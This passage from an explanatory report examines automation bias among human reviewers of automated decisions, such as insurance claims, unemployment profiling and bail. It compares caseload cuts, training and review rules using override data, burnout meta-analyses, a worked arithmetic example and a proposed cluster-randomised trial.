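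Liability can affect how much a reviewer relies on the software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarises responses to the Dutch draft on meaningful human intervention. Respondents asked how to keep responsibility for the whole process from landing on the reviewer. A reviewer who alone answers for wrong decisions, but cannot turn away claims when her queue is too long, may well follow the software whenever that is easier to defend.

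### How often reviewers change the outcome

The few available figures on how often people override automated recommendations vary widely. From 2014, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff did so in fewer than one case in 100. Accounts of the program attribute this to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective. In Kentucky, judges overrode roughly half of the recommendations to release defendants without money bail, although the law required them to give a reason.

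Judges have much more independence than employment clerks and needed only a few words on the phone to justify an override, which may explain much of the difference. But neither figure measures how well the review worked. The Polish clerks could have been doing their job perfectly if the program had put only one person in 100 in the wrong category. The Kentucky judges changed many outcomes, but studies of bail elsewhere suggest that many such overrides are mistakes.

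Companies' own review policies have been evaluated even less. At the software company that doubled its output per engineer, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as the volume grew, so a human review policy can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. The company's records do not show how many errors the lost reviews would have caught.

European employers could start collecting better evidence before the high-risk duties begin. A company could plant errors among its reviewers' cases now and again after December 2027, and see whether the reviewers caught more the second time. It would also have to record caseloads both times, because any improvement might come from lighter caseloads rather than from the rule's training and authority requirements.

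## Comparing work redesign, training and rules

An insurer that wants its reviewers to catch more of the software's errors can redesign their work, train them, or require them to check every recommendation. Separate experiments can't show which would help most. Practice with failures helped the students in the spacecraft experiment far more than extra seconds helped the crowd workers in Rastogi and colleagues' study. But the students were watching for a missing alarm, while the crowd workers were judging one prediction at a time, and this difference in tasks could explain the whole gap.

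A fair comparison would measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override under each remedy, and count the correct ones they override. Each remedy should cost the same, or the researchers should report the cost per error caught, because a course takes a few days while a lower caseload needs extra staff every day. The comparison also has to last long enough for the lessons of a course to fade, for managers to raise targets again and for reviewers to lose skills. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that a tool improves people's results in the short term while weakening their ability to do the work alone, so researchers would also need to test reviewers without the software.

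### Few direct comparisons

Direct comparisons of the three remedies are scarce. The two closest experiments compare kinds of work redesign. Swaroop and colleagues varied time pressure and when people received advice, and Zhi and colleagues varied the time limit and when people could use the chatbot. Neither experiment included training or a rule on review. The spacecraft experiment varied training but gave all students the same workload.

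Reviews of the research don't fill this gap. *Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) examined how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what might reduce it. According to a summary on the blog Ethical Psychology (2026), it covered 74 studies and found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The summary lists workload and time pressure among the influences, but the remedies it lists are accountability, training and changes to what the software displays, not extra time.

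Later reviews have a similar emphasis. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system and addressing their mental shortcuts. Raees and Papangelis describe a review by Romeo and colleagues that highlights AI literacy, expertise and explanations. These lists probably reflect what researchers can easily test. An experimenter can quickly change a screen or add a lesson, but needs an employer's agreement to change a caseload. The fact that the lists omit extra time is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't help.

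### Indirect evidence from physician burnout

Researchers have compared changes to work with measures aimed at individuals more often for burnout than for reliance on automated tools. Burnout is a work-related state whose main symptom is emotional exhaustion. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of controlled interventions to reduce burnout*, Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2017) pooled 20 comparisons covering 1,550 physicians. Twelve tested measures for individuals, such as mindfulness, exercise or communication training. Eight tested changes to the organisation, and five of those only rescheduled shifts or reduced workload.

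Physicians in the control groups scored about 18 on a scale of emotional exhaustion that runs from 0 to 54. The pooled results imply that individual measures lowered the score by about 1.7 points and organisational ones by about four (p = 0.04 for the difference). But the two kinds of measure were mostly tested in different trials, with different hospitals and physicians, and Panagioti and colleagues caution that these differences might account for the result.

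A later review, *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians* (Kiratipaisarl, Surawattanasakul and Sirikul, 2024), found no such advantage when it pooled 33 studies of doctors in specialist training. Individual measures reduced exhaustion by 0.25 standard deviations and organisational ones by 0.22, but the organisational result could be due to chance because only eight studies contributed to it. One of those eight tested deliveries of healthy snacks, which don't reduce a doctor's workload. Kiratipaisarl and colleagues rated all of this evidence as very low quality.

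Other reviews don't settle whether organisational or individual measures work better. Two of the 52 reviews covered by Aust, Møller and colleagues (2023) in *How effective are organizational-level interventions in improving the psychosocial work environment* compared the two approaches for burnout, and they reached opposite conclusions. Jacob, Malaiyappan and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers*, counted 39 studies of individual programmes and only seven of organisational ones, which they think is partly because individual programmes are easier to randomise. Among individual measures, coaching probably reduces burnout in physicians but mindfulness does not, according to a review of 99 trials reported in I.M. Matters' *Professional coaching effective for managing physician burnout, review finds* (2025).

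Even a clear reduction in burnout would be weak evidence that people relied less on automated tools. A claims reviewer with a lighter caseload might feel much better because she takes proper breaks, and still accept every recommendation without reading it. The burnout research is more useful for deciding how long a trial should run. In the review by Kiratipaisarl and colleagues, organisational measures that ran for at least six months reduced exhaustion by 0.33 standard deviations, while shorter ones made no clear difference. A trial that lasts a few weeks might therefore miss the benefit of a lower caseload.

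### The ranking used in patient safety

Hospitals that investigate accidents often rank remedies using the action hierarchy, which also provides only indirect evidence. It places changes to equipment, buildings and processes above remedies that depend on people remembering what to do. The *Action Hierarchy Tool* from CMPA, an association that defends Canadian doctors, lists double checks, warnings, new policies and training as weaker actions. A rule that a person must review the software's recommendation is a new policy that requires a double check, so it counts as a weaker action on both grounds. The Minnesota Department of Health advises that training and policy changes are often necessary but unlikely to be enough on their own.

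It is less clear where a lower caseload belongs in the ranking. A copy of the hierarchy from the Syndicate of Hospitals in Lebanon mentions balanced staffing and workload as part of leadership involvement, apparently a stronger action. But *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) applied a related hierarchy to 42 safety measures planned by four British hospital teams, and 35 fell in the weakest tier, including restructured shifts and better use of staff with different skills. Some versions, such as the one in *A scoping review of patient safety research*, also put automation near the top, so a hospital that followed them could respond to overreliance by buying more software.

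Liberati and colleagues object that the hierarchy ranks measures by their presumed effectiveness and ignores how well they fit the problem. Training can mean a lecture or a realistic simulation, and it may be the best remedy when staff lack knowledge. Teaching the reviewer to read policies should help if she checks claims and misses the errors, but not if she never opens the files.

Employers may also be more likely to carry out the weaker measures. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2*, a study of 148 corrective actions at one hospital, reports that staff completed 98% of the weak actions and 81% of the intermediate ones. If the insurer would abandon a staffing plan but hold a training course, the course can do more good.

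### A worked comparison

Without direct evidence, arithmetic can at least show what each remedy has to achieve. The claims reviewer again has 120 claims to process in a 480-minute day. Processing a claim takes two minutes and checking it takes six more, so she has time to check only 40. If she picks them at random, she catches 20% of all errors.

| Remedy | Claims checked | Errors a check catches | Share of all errors caught | Added staff |
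|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 120 | 60% | 20% | None |
| Caseload cut to 90 | 50 of 90 | 60% | 33% | One-third more |
| Training | 40 of 120 | 75% | 25% | None |
| Rule that she must check every claim | 120 of 120 | 20% | 20% | None |
| Same checks, aimed at risky claims | 40 of 120 | 60% | 42% | None |

The rule achieves nothing in this example because it leaves two minutes per check instead of six, and the example assumes that the catch rate falls in proportion. Aiming the checks does best because the example assumes that the 40 chosen claims contain 70% of the errors. The insurer could aim the checks by sorting claims by the software's confidence, teaching reviewers which claims the software gets wrong or writing a rule that lists the claims to check, so this approach doesn't belong to just one of the three remedies.

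Each result depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

| Remedy | Assumption | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload cut to 90 | She spends all the freed time on checking | Below training if she makes fewer than 38 checks a day |
| Training | She catches more, but a check still takes six minutes | Above the caseload cut if a check also takes less than 4.5 minutes |
| Rule that she must check every claim | A check that is a third as long catches a third as many errors | Above the caseload cut if a two-minute check catches more than a third of errors |
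| Same checks, aimed at risky claims | The 40 claims contain 70% of the errors | Below the caseload cut if they contain less than 56% |

The assumption about the rule seems the weakest. A reviewer can spot a wrong policy number within a minute, so two minutes might be enough to catch 40% of errors, which would make the rule almost as effective as targeted checks. But if most errors lie deep in a medical file, short checks might catch almost none, and the rule would be worse than making no change.

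Hasty checks can also create errors. Suppose she wrongly overrides 1% of the correct recommendations she checks. On an average day the software is wrong on six claims. Under the rule, she would catch 1.2 of these but add about 1.1 errors of her own. With 40 longer checks, she would also catch 1.2 but add about 0.4. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that automation bias is more likely when an organisation's policies don't match its goals. An example would be a rule to check everything when the caseload allows two minutes per check.

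The figure for targeted checks may be optimistic too, because Rastogi and colleagues' plan to give people more time for doubtful cases did not improve overall accuracy. Reviewers may also learn to accept every unlisted claim without checking it.

At equal cost, however, the course would help her catch many more errors than extra staff would, if it works as assumed and its effect lasts a year. A 20-hour course takes about 1% of her working year. Ignoring the trainer's fee, the same money would pay for 1% more staff and cut her caseload from 120 to about 119. She would still catch only about 20% of errors, compared with 25% after the course.

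Training that only makes checks more accurate has a limited effect. An employee who checks one insurance claim in three would catch only a third of all errors, even if she caught every error in the claims she checked. An insurer that wants her to catch half of them also has to direct her checks to the claims most likely to contain errors, make the checks faster or give her more time.

The remedies can also strengthen each other, because more accurate checking helps more when someone makes more checks. With both the course and 90 claims a day, she would catch 42% of errors, compared with 38% if the separate gains of 13 and five percentage points were simply added to the original 20%.

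### A trial that could settle it

Panagioti and colleagues call for large trials of organisational change that randomise whole groups of staff, and a trial on reliance should do the same. An insurer would randomise teams rather than individual reviewers, because colleagues share queues and tell each other what they learn in training. One group of teams would keep the usual workload of 120 claims per reviewer. Each of the other groups would get one of the following: a reduced workload of 90 claims per reviewer, a training course, a rule to check every claim, a daily list of the 40 riskiest claims, or both the reduced workload and the course.

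The participants should be the insurer's own reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. The experts may also have been better at spotting errors, but either explanation is a reason not to rely on crowd workers.

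The insurer would plant the same share of wrong recommendations in every group's claims, count right and wrong overrides, and log how long reviewers had each file open. It should tell all the teams that some claims are tests. This might make reviewers more careful, but it would do so in every group.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose the true catch rates are 25% with the course and 33% with 90 claims, as in the example. If reviewers' results were independent, the insurer would need about 470 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But reviewers in the same team tend to get similar results, partly because they share a manager. If that similarity is as strong as Panagioti and colleagues assumed for burnout trials (an intra-class correlation of 0.02), and each team sees 100 planted errors, the trial needs about 14 teams per group, or 84 in all. Several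 insurers might have to run it together. A smaller trial could drop some groups, but it should keep the one with both remedies, since its result can't be worked out from the others.

The insurer should count the errors in the second month and again in the twelfth. By the twelfth month, reviewers may have forgotten the course, and those with 90 claims may have stopped using the extra time to check. The insurer would also have to promise not to raise caseloads or reward speed during the year, and record actual caseloads because managers might raise them anyway. It could calculate the cost of each additional error caught from its records of staff hours and course fees.

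The insurer would measure dependence by having all the reviewers decide a batch of claims without the software before the trial and again after a year. If reviewers with 90 claims kept their accuracy while those with 120 lost some, the lighter caseload probably helped the first group keep their skills. To find out how much of any loss the software itself caused, the insurer would also need a group that worked without it all year.
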